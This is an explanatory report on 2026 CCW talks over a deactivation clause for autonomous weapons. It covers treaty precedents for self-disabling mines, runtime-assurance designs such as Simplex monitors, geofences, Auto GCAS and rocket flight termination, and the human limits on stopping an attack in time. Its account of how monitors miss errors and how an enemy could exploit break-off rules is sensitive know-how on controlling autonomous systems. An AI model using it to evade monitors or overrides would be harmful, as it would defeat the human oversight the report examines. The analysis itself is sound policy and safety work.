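Human Rights Watch and the ICRC wanted to keep the measure. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called on negotiators to preserve all four measures in the paragraph and their detail. Others asked for changes on 1 September, when the stopping clause was temporarily numbered paragraph 38(d). The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) gives a transcript of that afternoon's debate. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, which is not an official record, so the delegates' exact words may differ.

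### What governments said about the clause

The United States objected to "in a timely manner", arguing that the laws of war do not impose time limits on weapons in the abstract. It proposed replacing the clause with one on measures, "to the extent feasible", to neutralize or deactivate a weapon "when it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated". It also proposed a new clause on feasible measures to call off, pause or redirect an attack, or to "monitor and intervene" while the weapon is operating.

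The two proposals separate problems that the original clause combined. The first covers munitions that no longer serve their purpose, such as one circling over a battlefield that the troops have left, and the second covers attacks already under way, such as a munition diving on a tractor. Neither proposal specifies whether a person or a machine should trigger the stop, and either a human operator or an automated runtime monitor could "monitor and intervene." The delegate described three measures as always necessary under the law: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. The delegate did not include the stopping measures because, in the American view, they are sometimes not feasible.

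China proposed moving the requirement earlier, to when states develop these weapons, and said that "appropriate deactivation and self-destruction capabilities should be incorporated as needed". Its delegate gave the example of small weapons that deactivate automatically after losing their connection. This wording would have explicitly restored the automatic option, but "as needed" would have let each state decide whether its weapons required any stop.

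Sri Lanka argued nearly the opposite, that timely deactivation requires real-time human control because otherwise nobody might be legally responsible for what the weapon did. The United Arab Emirates supported the clause as it stood and called the power to deactivate a part of effective human control, useful if a weapon departs from its task or from the law. Ecuador also wanted to keep the clause. Of these governments, Sri Lanka came closest to asking for a human stop, though it also acknowledged that control is difficult to exercise in real operations and welcomed attempts at a compromise.

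Governments and the ICRC also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. The ICRC said all of them are required for any autonomous weapon, but noted that the stopping clause requires only that a user be able to deactivate the weapon. Israel wanted the list introduced with "can include, where appropriate". Canada and Australia also opposed wording that would require every measure in every case. If the list is optional, a state could leave out the stopping clause and would not have to choose between human and automatic stops.

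### Can a machine exercise control?

A dispute over word order also raised the question of human versus automated control. Earlier drafts referred to "human judgement and control", and the chair proposed a compromise, "control and human judgment", in which "human" describes only the judgement. The United States had already refused the term "human control" in March, when it suggested "good faith human judgement and care" (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*).

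Pakistan objected that this could be read to mean that "a machine could control itself". Its delegate listed tasks that only people do, including limiting the area, setting the target profile and retaining the ability to deactivate. Human Rights Watch also urged that "human" apply to both words. Greece accepted the new order because the chair's next sentence specified that humans exercise the control, directly or indirectly. That sentence weakens Pakistan's objection, but "indirectly" can easily be read to include a stop that someone programs beforehand.

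Finland made the clearest case for letting machines stop an attack, in response to an Irish proposal that people must "retain the capacity to give effect to" their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. The Finnish delegate said that every weapon has a point after which people can no longer abort the attack, but that an autonomous weapon's "onboard intelligence and self-control" can abort it at any point of the operation. Singapore also objected that in air defence a person may have only seconds to intervene.

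Finland's argument is partly right. If jamming cuts the link to the munition during its dive, onboard software may still be able to pull it up when the operator cannot. But "at any point" is too strong, because even the software cannot pull the munition up in the last few metres. The software also has to recognise that something is wrong.

Norway, which is a NATO member like Finland, read the Irish proposal differently. In its view, the wording did not require constant control, but anyone legally required to make a judgement at a certain moment had to be able to apply that judgement to the weapon at that moment. Norway also proposed adding that circumstances may change and require people to reassess an attack, so a decision before launch would not always be enough. A munition that nobody can contact could meet Finland's standard by aborting on its own, but it would struggle to meet Norway's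 if an ambulance drove up beside the target and only the operator knew. NATO's governability principle is broad enough for both governments to endorse.

### Did the clause survive?

On 2 September the chair sent the paragraph on human involvement to an evening session open only to the treaty's parties, according to a United Nations transcript. A revised draft followed the next day, and India's delegate called the paragraphs on the human element "in a good shape". The group adopted its final report by consensus at the end of the week. The talks ran late on Friday evening, when the chair asked delegates to "stop the clock", and Human Rights Watch says they ended in the early hours of 5 September.

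Accounts of the adopted text do not make clear whether it kept the deactivation clause. In the July draft, mission parameters were the third measure and deactivation the fourth. By the last day, when Türkiye recorded its understanding of paragraph 36(d), that paragraph concerned changes to a weapon's mission parameters. Negotiators had evidently rearranged the list or added to it, so deactivation may have moved to a later letter or been dropped.

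Human Rights Watch's list of what was cut from the final version includes references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, but not deactivation. Days earlier, Human Rights Watch had singled out deactivation as something to keep, so it would probably have noticed the loss. This is modest evidence that a clause on deactivation survived in some form, but it does not show whether the clause still demanded a timely stop or had adopted the American wording "to the extent feasible". UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the adopted report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

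The report contains only elements for a possible agreement, which limits the effect any surviving clause could have. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that these elements create no new legal obligations, and that references to control and human judgement do not require constant direct human control.

The next decision was due at the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records the chair telling a preparatory meeting that the group recommended that the conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue the work. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding treaty, 70 of them parties to the convention. At the preparatory meeting, Austria pressed for a mandate to negotiate. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions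 and wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of human control. Endorsing the elements would not by itself oblige any state to fit a human or automatic stop.

### Treaties that require weapons to stop themselves

Ukraine's delegate defended the disputed list by citing parallels dating back to the Hague Conventions of 1907, apparently with the deactivation clause in mind. The eighth of those conventions, on naval mines and torpedoes, requires automatic stops. Amended Protocol II also requires them for many landmines and sets numerical limits on how often the mechanism may fail.

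| Weapon | When it must become harmless | Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Unanchored contact mine | Within one hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it | Hague Convention VIII, 1907 |
| Anchored contact mine | As soon as it breaks loose from its mooring | Hague Convention VIII |
| Torpedo | When it has missed its mark | Hague Convention VIII |
| Anti-personnel mine delivered by aircraft, artillery or similar means | At most 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most 1 in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days | Amended Protocol II, 1996 |
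| Other mines delivered in the same way, such as anti-vehicle mines | When the mine no longer serves its military purpose, to the extent feasible; no numerical limit | Amended Protocol II |

The rule on unanchored mines is an early answer to lost contact. Once the person who laid the mine no longer controls it, a mechanism must make it harmless within an hour. The Arms Control Association proposed much the same for autonomous systems in 2019. The mine rule did not need to specify a safe state beyond "harmless", because a mine that shuts off in the water is less dangerous than a drone that shuts off in flight.

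Under the 1996 limits, if an aircraft scatters 10,000 anti-personnel mines, up to 1,000 may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, typically a battery that runs down, and no more than ten of the 10,000 may still work after 120 days. If 1,000 mines do fail to self-destruct, the back-up must disable about 99% of them. The drafters assumed that an automatic stop would sometimes fail, so they limited how often it may do so and required a second mechanism that works differently.

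Amended Protocol II also allows a choice between human monitoring and automatic mechanisms. Troops may lay anti-personnel mines by hand without these mechanisms if the mines are in a marked area that is monitored by military personnel and fenced or otherwise protected to keep civilians out. If troops rely on the mechanisms instead, the mechanisms must meet the failure limits. The December 2025 rolling text offered a similar choice, but it asked only that human deactivation be "timely" and set no standard for the automatic mechanisms.

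In 1907, governments agreed to rules on naval mines that not every navy could yet meet, and states whose mines fell short undertook to convert them as soon as possible. The 1996 protocol likewise let states defer the self-destruction rules for existing anti-personnel mines for up to nine years. The American proposal of September 2026 drew instead on the protocol's more lenient rule for other remotely delivered mines, in Article 6(3), which applies "to the extent feasible". The proposal borrowed that phrase and the test of military purpose but left out the requirement that the mechanism be automatic, so a human stop could also satisfy the proposed rule for autonomous weapons.

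Automation was a practical choice for mines. Nobody can send a command to a drifting contact mine, and soldiers seldom return to collect mines scattered from the air, so a human stop was hardly available. The mechanisms could also be simple because they respond to elapsed time, a broken mooring or a missed target. They do not have to detect whether the weapon is about to hit the wrong thing. A scattered mine can explode under a farm tractor on the tenth day without breaking the rule on self-destruction.

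## How does an automatic stop work?

Every automatic stop has a condition that a machine can check and an action that follows when the condition is met. In the self-deactivating mines of the 1996 protocol, the condition is little more than elapsed time. In some modern fighters, a computer repeatedly calculates whether the aircraft can still avoid the ground, and takes control from the pilot just before a crash becomes unavoidable.

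### Limits on time, area and number of attacks

The simplest automatic stops enforce limits that a person sets in advance. Suppose the platoon gives the loitering munition forty minutes and an area on the map, and the frigate's captain allows the gun three engagements before it must hold fire and wait for a new order. The weapons need only a clock, an estimate of position and a counter to enforce these limits. They do not have to recognise what they are attacking, so engineers can test these stops thoroughly. However, the limits do not protect a farmer inside the area, because they do not depend on what the weapon is attacking.

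A munition that cruises at 100 kilometres an hour could be 67 kilometres away after forty minutes, so designers usually need an area limit, called a geofence, as well as a time limit. The software compares the munition's estimated position with the boundary many times a second and turns the munition back when it gets too close. If the munition needs 60 metres to turn and its position estimate could be off by up to 15 metres, it has to start turning 75 metres inside the boundary. The software also has to check where a dive would end, since a munition inside the area can dive at something outside it.

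A cap on the number of engagements limits the damage from a repeated mistake. If a gun capped at three engagements misidentifies a formation of friendly helicopters, it stops after the third engagement. However, it would also stay idle when a fourth missile arrived, unless a sailor renewed its permission to fire in time.

### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer is a countdown that working software must keep resetting. A gun's control program might send a pulse every tenth of a second to a separate circuit, and each pulse restarts a half-second countdown. If the program freezes, the pulses stop, the countdown reaches zero and the circuit cuts power to the firing mechanism. The circuit must be separate because a frozen program cannot report its own failure.

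Engineers often call the regular pulse a heartbeat. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) recommends monitoring for missing heartbeats and using "reasonableness checks", which test whether incoming data fall within a believable range. A reasonableness check would catch an altimeter reading that put a flying drone 3,000 metres underground. Neither check would catch a program that has mistaken a helicopter for a missile, because the program still sends its pulses on time and its data look normal.

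In ordinary computers, a watchdog usually restarts a frozen program. On a weapon, the designer must also decide whether the restarted program may fire immediately or must wait for approval from someone with restart authority.

### When the link fails

Lost-link behaviour often begins with the same kind of countdown. For example, the munition expects a message from the operator's terminal every second and treats the link as lost after a set period of silence. A two-second period will cause a false stop if a hill blocks the signal for three seconds, but with a one-minute period the munition can fly another 1.7 kilometres before it responds.

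The response can have several stages. The munition might first climb and circle to regain the signal, then return along a stored route after two minutes, and finally land or destroy itself if the battery runs low. Each stage depends on equipment that may also have failed. For instance, a munition that navigates by satellite may be unable to return if the enemy is jamming satellite signals as well as the radio link.

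The right response also depends on what the munition was doing when the link failed. If it was still searching, little is lost by ending the search. If it was already diving at a target the operator had approved, breaking off may waste a sound attack, but continuing leaves the operator no chance to correct a mistake. The HALO Act would block new targets when the link fails but permit attacks on targets already selected, so the software would need a reliable record of those targets.

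When a munition loses its link, the operator can no longer stop it, even though the munition may be working properly. Lost-link behaviour therefore replaces the human stop, but it does not address a faulty munition whose link still works.

### A simple backup for a complex controller

The stops described so far respond to a time limit, a boundary or a lost signal. Runtime assurance is a more ambitious method, in which a separate mechanism checks the main controller's commands while the system is running and replaces any that would break a safety limit.

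The best-known design for an automatic stop is the Simplex architecture. It has a main controller that performs well but nobody has proved safe, and a simpler backup controller that engineers trust. It also has a runtime monitor and a switch between the two controllers. In the munition, the main controller could be a neural network that steers towards targets, and the backup could be a short program that levels the wings, climbs and circles. Hobbs and colleagues give circling as an example of a safe condition for fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop as a car can.

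One common form of Simplex repeats the following steps many times a second:

1. The main controller proposes its next command, such as a steeper dive.
2. The monitor calculates where that command would put the munition a fraction of a second later.
3. The monitor simulates the backup taking over from that point, and checks whether it could reach its circling pattern without breaking a limit on the way.
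4. If the backup could do so, the switch lets the command through. Otherwise, the switch discards the command and gives control to the backup.

The main advantage of Simplex is that engineers have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the backup, so they can retrain or replace the neural network without repeating that work. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for systems with learned components because testing and verification before deployment cannot guarantee that a system will behave only as its designers anticipated.

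A second copy of the neural network would not provide the same protection, because two copies trained on the same pictures may both mistake the same tractor for a tank. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that redundancy in general remains vulnerable to faults that the duplicated components share. The backup in Simplex works differently from the main controller, so the two are less likely to fail together.

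Some designs check the backup's plans during operation, so engineers do not have to prove the backup safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes one such design. If the backup cannot find a new safe plan, the system follows the last one that passed the check. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s and occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. Such proofs apply to a mathematical model of the aircraft, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the proofs no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from its model.

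### Switching before it is too late

The monitor must act while the backup can still recover. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate this with a car travelling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. The car has not hit anything, so it has broken no safety limit yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

The last safe moment to brake depends on the car's braking distance. A car travelling at speed *v* that can slow down at a rate *a* needs a distance of *v*² / 2*a* to stop. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 25 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks. At 26 metres from the wall the car can still stop, but if the main controller keeps its speed until the next check, the car will be 24 metres away and unable to stop in time. The monitor therefore has to brake at 26 metres, before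 anything looks wrong.

*Certified Control* (2021) uses the term "recovery region" for the set of states from which the backup can always recover. The system should switch to the backup at the edge of this region rather than wait until it reaches the danger. If the munition needs 60 metres of height to pull out of its dive, a rule that makes it climb away at 50 metres will always act too late. Below 60 metres the designer would need a different backup, such as steering towards open ground or destroying the munition.

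Engineers can calculate the recovery region in advance or have the monitor simulate the backup during operation, as in the steps above. Advance calculation needs less computing power on board, but it becomes impractical for complicated systems. Simulation works better in changing surroundings, although its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they extend. With either method, designers add a margin for errors in sensors and models. A wider margin makes the backup take over unnecessarily more often. A backup that can brake or climb harder allows a later switch.

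Designers must also decide when the main controller gets control back. In an unlatched design, it regains control as soon as the system is back within its limits. A latched design keeps the backup in control until a separate condition is met, such as approval from a person who has assessed the problem. The HALO Act would impose such a condition by requiring a human evaluation before an attack could resume.

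A system with several limits may be unable to respect them all. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft about to hit the ground and cross a geofence at the same time. If its design deals with the most critical threat first, the aircraft may climb to safety and cross the geofence on the way. In a munition, the same choice could send a live warhead over a town, so the designer has to rank the limits before launch.

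### Unfamiliar inputs

A Simplex monitor can only enforce limits that engineers can define using trusted measurements, such as height, speed and position. It cannot check whether a vehicle is a tank, because the munition's only evidence is the camera image, which its neural network may have misread. One partial remedy is out-of-distribution detection, in which a different kind of monitor checks whether the image resembles those the network was trained on.

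One method uses the network's internal calculations. The network converts each picture into a long list of numbers that describe its features, and similar pictures tend to produce similar lists. Engineers record the lists for the training pictures, and the monitor flags a new picture as unfamiliar if its list is further from them than a set threshold. Another method is to train several networks separately and flag pictures on which they disagree. A network's confidence score is a weaker guide, because it can be very high for pictures unlike any in the training data.

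A munition can make a mistake with a familiar picture and can also handle an unfamiliar one correctly. The table shows four possible cases for a munition that breaks off its attack whenever its monitor flags the picture.

| | The network is right | The network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar picture** | It recognises a tank in a dry field, and the attack continues. | It mistakes a tractor at an ordinary angle for a tank. The monitor does not react, and the munition attacks. |
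| **Unfamiliar picture** | It recognises a tank under fresh snow, but the monitor causes a false stop. | It mistakes a tractor in thick smoke for a tank, and the monitor stops the attack. |

The threshold designers set affects how many false and missed stops occur, but no setting eliminates both. Designers can make false stops less disruptive by having the response depend on what the munition is doing. Snow on the ground hardly matters while the munition is circling, so the monitor could only log it. Just before a dive, the munition could prompt the operator to check the image, and break off if the operator didn't respond. The Defense Innovation Board suggested both kinds of response in 2019.

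### Auto GCAS: taking over from a fighter pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, applies runtime assurance to a human pilot. It takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground, pulls it clear and returns control to the pilot. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites US Air Force statistics showing that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Lockheed Martin developed the system with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, and it entered service on F-16s in late 2014.

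Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue by Auto GCAS in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, called "two recover" over the radio three times, but the student could not respond. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had recognised the danger and given the right order in time, but had no way to control the student's aircraft.

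The system compares the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery with a digital map of the terrain. When that path would come within a safety margin of the ground, the system rolls the aircraft to wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, a manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance. It ends the manoeuvre as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions only third. Because avoiding harm comes first, the system does not activate during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when equipment it depends on has failed. The FAA VAIL Project's *gcas introduction* explains that the system disables itself if it cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, because it might otherwise pull the aircraft into the ground.

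To avoid interfering, the system waits until an alert pilot would already have acted. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, engineers decided not to count an intervention as a nuisance if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the point at which a recovery would just scrape the ground. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 2024 report for the US aviation regulator, *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki likewise found that pilots of small civilian aircraft often ignore or disable collision warnings that go off too readily.

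Auto GCAS does not wait for the pilot's consent, since the pilot may be unconscious, but a conscious pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one by hand, or turn the system off. A second mode with smaller margins allows very low flying but gives less protection. LeClair and colleagues recommend combining automatic activation with a manual disconnect in civilian aircraft too, to protect against rare mistaken activations.

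Flight testers completed 141 hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries before the system entered service, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a 2 December report on plans to fit the system to Israel's F-16s, says the head of the company's Israeli division put the totals at at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. These figures may be out of date, because the Air Force Safety Center can take up to three months to review a possible save, according to Asia Times.

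The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from this kind of crash. Counting saves does not test that estimate because the count omits crashes the system failed to prevent. The US military is nevertheless extending the system's use. The F-35 received it in 2019, and Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the Navy will begin installing it on Super Hornet and Growler jets.

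### Rockets that destroy themselves

An autonomous flight safety system destroys a rocket that strays off course before it can endanger people on the ground. Vandenberg Space Force Base's *30th safety personnel prove integral to automated system’s integration* describes the human stop it replaced, in which a Mission Flight Control Officer used tracking data to compare the rocket's path with its planned trajectory and with zones it must not enter. If the rocket broke the rules, the officer sent a command that armed the destruct system and dispersed the propellants.

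After allowing for the time needed to send the command, the officer had only 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide whether to destroy the rocket, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*. Deciding in haste, the officer could destroy a rocket that posed no danger.

The automatic system moves this decision to a computer on the rocket. Bull and Lanzi explain in *An Autonomous Flight Safety System* that engineers configure the computer with agreed rules before each flight. According to Patrick Space Force Base's *New flight termination system improves launch tempo*, the computer uses satellite positioning to determine whether the rocket is leaving its course, and issues a destruct command if the rocket cannot correct itself. Hills, distance and transmission faults cannot block this command because it does not travel by radio from the ground.

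Faster decisions were only one reason for the change, and official accounts put more emphasis on money and the number of launches. Herman's *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space* cites ageing infrastructure and a launch workforce that was shrinking while launches held steady or increased. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*, a Space Force commander estimated that a launch needs about 16 range systems with a human-commanded system and about five with an automatic one.

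The Air Force first flew the system in "shadow" mode on several launches, with the older system still in control. In February 2017 the new system became the main destruct mechanism for the first time, on a Falcon 9 rocket, according to Spaceflight Now's *Auto-destruct system seen as a key to ramping up launch tempos*. The Space Force later required launches from its ranges to use such systems by 2025.

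On launches with the automatic system, the officer no longer orders destruction, and the ground transmitters cannot destroy the rocket, according to Vandenberg Space Force Base's *New automated system ensures launch safety*. The base's safety chief, Colonel Andy Wulfestieg, described this as "the same level of safety" in a different way. People still write and approve the rules, but nobody can intervene if the rocket does something the rules do not cover. The technology did not require removing the human stop, since Bull and Lanzi designed their system to either replace the human-controlled one or operate alongside it.

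### Why combat is harder

Both systems deal with a hazard that instruments can measure. Auto GCAS needs the aircraft's position, its speed and a terrain map, and the rocket's computer needs the rocket's position and a set of boundaries. Instruments can also check some limits on weapons, such as the munition's search area or the direction of the frigate's gun. But no instrument can directly measure whether a vehicle is a military target or whether the soldiers beside it are surrendering.

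The right response is also clearer for the aircraft and the rocket than for the frigate's gun. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, pulling up is almost always better than continuing. Destroying a stray rocket wastes an expensive vehicle, but launch planners can keep people away from where debris is likely to fall. The frigate's gun has no response that is safe in every case, and even holding fire can be dangerous.

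Finally, neither system was built to face an opponent who studies its rules. The mountains on a terrain map stay where they are, and nobody on a launch range tries to make a healthy rocket appear off course. In war, an enemy who learned what makes a munition break off could try to create those conditions around every tank.

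## Can a human operator stop the system in time?

An operator watching the loitering munition's video may notice something that its instruments cannot measure, such as a farmer waving from the vehicle it is diving at. The operator then has to understand what is wrong, decide to act and send a command, and the command has to take effect. The weapon carries on during all five steps, so a human stop works only if:

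time to notice + understand + decide + send + take effect < time until the harm becomes unavoidable

### Adding up the seconds

The figures below are illustrative.

| Step | Munition diving on a tractor | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The operator sees that a dive has begun and that the vehicle looks odd. | 5 |
| Understand | The operator recognises a tractor. | 2 |
| Decide | The operator chooses to break off the attack. | 2 |
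| Send | The operator presses the control, and the radio link carries the command. | 1 |
| Take effect | The munition begins to pull up. | 1 |
| Total | | 11 |

If the munition dives 1,000 metres straight down at 50 metres a second, it hits the ground after 20 seconds. An 11-second stop takes effect at a height of 450 metres, in time to save the farmer. If the munition needs 60 metres to pull out, the stop must take effect within 18.8 seconds, which leaves the operator 7.8 seconds to spare. An operator who spends the first ten seconds of the dive answering a radio call will be too late.

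An operator who supervises several munitions quickly runs out of spare time. If two of them dive on the wrong vehicles at the same moment, the operator sends the first stop command after 10 seconds and only then turns to the second video. The second command takes effect at about 21 seconds, after the second munition has hit.

The frigate's gun allows much less time. Suppose it fires within 4 seconds of mistaking a friendly helicopter for a missile. A sailor who needs 11 seconds cannot prevent this. Even if the console is wired to the gun, so that sending the command and stopping the gun take no time, the other steps add up to 9 seconds.

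A late stop can still limit the damage. If the gun engages a new target every 4 seconds, and the first burst alerts the sailor, engagements begin at 0, 4 and 8 seconds. The stop arrives at 11 seconds and prevents a fourth. However, a preset limit of three engagements would also have prevented the fourth, even with nobody at the console.

### Watching for hours

The five seconds allowed for noticing are based on the operator watching the screen attentively. Psychologists have known since Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s that people struggle to sustain this attention. Mackworth's participants watched a simulated radar-type display for infrequent signals, and their accuracy fell markedly within the first 30 minutes, according to *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* (2026). Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement.

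People watching for rare signals can start to miss more of them within minutes. In one laboratory task, participants watch a stream of images, most of which last 0.8 seconds, and respond only to the one in ten that lasts 1.12 seconds. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) reports that their detection rate drops within three minutes. Skinner and Giesbrecht caution that detection rates can fall because people become worse at telling the signal from the background or because they start to demand stronger evidence before responding. Many experiments cannot separate the two causes because participants raise so few false alarms to begin with.

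The difference matters for weapons because the two problems have different remedies. An operator who can no longer tell tractors from tanks needs to rest or be replaced. One who recognizes the tractor but has become reluctant to intervene may need different instructions about when to stop an attack.

An experiment by Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, came closer to the munition operator's job. For four hours, participants supervised several simulated uncrewed vehicles that needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They were distracted almost half the time and became less able to sustain their attention over the session, but their reaction times to system-generated events generally decreased. Bored people can apparently still respond quickly to a prompt, but a munition operator has to notice a tractor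 on a video feed without one.

The second-best performer in that experiment was often distracted but kept switching back to the task. A munition operator could use the same strategy only if each lapse in attention were shorter than the 7.8 seconds to spare.

There is some dispute about how well such results apply to military work. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, cite the psychologist Peter Hancock, who attributes the vigilance decrement to laboratory displays that bore people and take away their sense of control. Real equipment need not have those features. Joel Warm and colleagues argue instead that automation itself causes the problem by turning active controllers into monitors, however good the display. Wohleber et al. also describe military drone missions as often monotonous.

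Evidence from working professionals gives some support to Warm's view. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (2026), a systematic review, finds lapses of vigilance throughout incident and accident records and lists slower responses when automation handles routine tasks as a typical failure. A crew expecting a missile is probably more alert than a laboratory volunteer, but most watches are quiet. The technician assigned to the Stark's gun had left the control room when the missiles came.

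### From watching to acting

The best measurements of the next steps come from cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they cannot handle, then signal the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these handovers and defines takeover time as the interval from the car's signal to the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees.

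An earlier analysis that they cite found an average of 2.72 seconds, and the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers responded faster in real cars than in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded. Busy surroundings slow people down. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Most studies also find a long tail of slow responses, so a system that allows only the average time will not give some people enough.

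A person who has taken over the controls may still need time to regain control of the situation. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* divided 540 takeovers into two stages. Drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and press the takeover button, then another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the car. The slowest took 21.2 seconds to complete the second stage.

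Results from real roads are similar. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers who were supervising cars that controlled their own speed and steering. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of those cases, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the driver took over than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the danger peaked on average about 1.2 seconds after the takeover.

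In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, these drivers began braking or steering before the automation disengaged. This is good evidence that people can spot trouble for themselves, but the data include only takeovers that happened, so they cannot be used to determine how often a driver should have intervened and did not.

Prompting the driver to take over doesn't help if the prompt comes too late. In tests of two production cars, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that the prompt came only about half a second before the car left its lane.

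Stopping a weapon may be quicker than taking over a car, because a sailor who orders a gun to hold fire does not have to aim it afterwards. But a munition's operator depends on a small picture sent by radio, while a driver sees the road directly and feels the car move.

### Believing the label

An operator may check the screen in time to stop an attack but let it continue because the software has labelled a tractor as a tank. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. This bias was one factor in two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile batteries misidentified and shot down friendly aircraft, killing three people.

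*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on a similar task with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether a partly or wholly obscured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then received advice, which could be right or wrong, and had a chance to change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described to participants as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training.

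Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20% for people with the least, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. People who had done well in practice also changed their answers less often. Those with a perfect practice score did so after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got every practice aircraft wrong.

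Changing an answer is an imperfect measure of automation bias, because taking the advice was often reasonable. Some of the advice was correct, and the participants were poor at the task. During practice, without a time limit, they correctly identified an average of 2.65 out of 5 aircraft, when guessing would have given 2.5.

Horowitz and Kahn looked at cases where people with little confidence in their own skill switched answers and either corrected a mistake or introduced one. Roughly half of these switches were corrections among people with little background in AI, rising to nearly 70% among those with the most. Experience therefore seems to help people tell good advice from bad, as well as making them more sceptical.

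The participants were members of the public answering a survey, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little because fairly junior personnel would do such identification work and there is no reason to expect them to judge differently. Their claim seems too strong for the frigate, where a trained sailor has seen far more than five practice aircraft. The general pattern is more likely to carry over than the exact percentages.

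In a later article on AI and nuclear stability, Horowitz (2026) suggests that automation bias may become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. The experiment supports this only for people who already have a moderate background. Among complete newcomers, a little familiarity increased reliance on the machine.

### What people notice and sensors do not

The strongest reason to keep a person watching is that the weapon does not measure some of the evidence that it is making a mistake. Ramos (2026) makes this case in *We Shot the Wrong People*, drawing on experience of leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use behaviour, context and social cues to judge which, while software compares patterns of pixels with patterns it has learned.

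Ramos also describes a human mistake. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was closing in. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks an AI system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but still wants a person to make the decision.

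The argument applies more to the munition than to the gun. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over the open ocean, where there is little they could misidentify, and objects mainly to their use in close ground combat. Farmland with tractors, tanks and people on foot is more like close ground combat.

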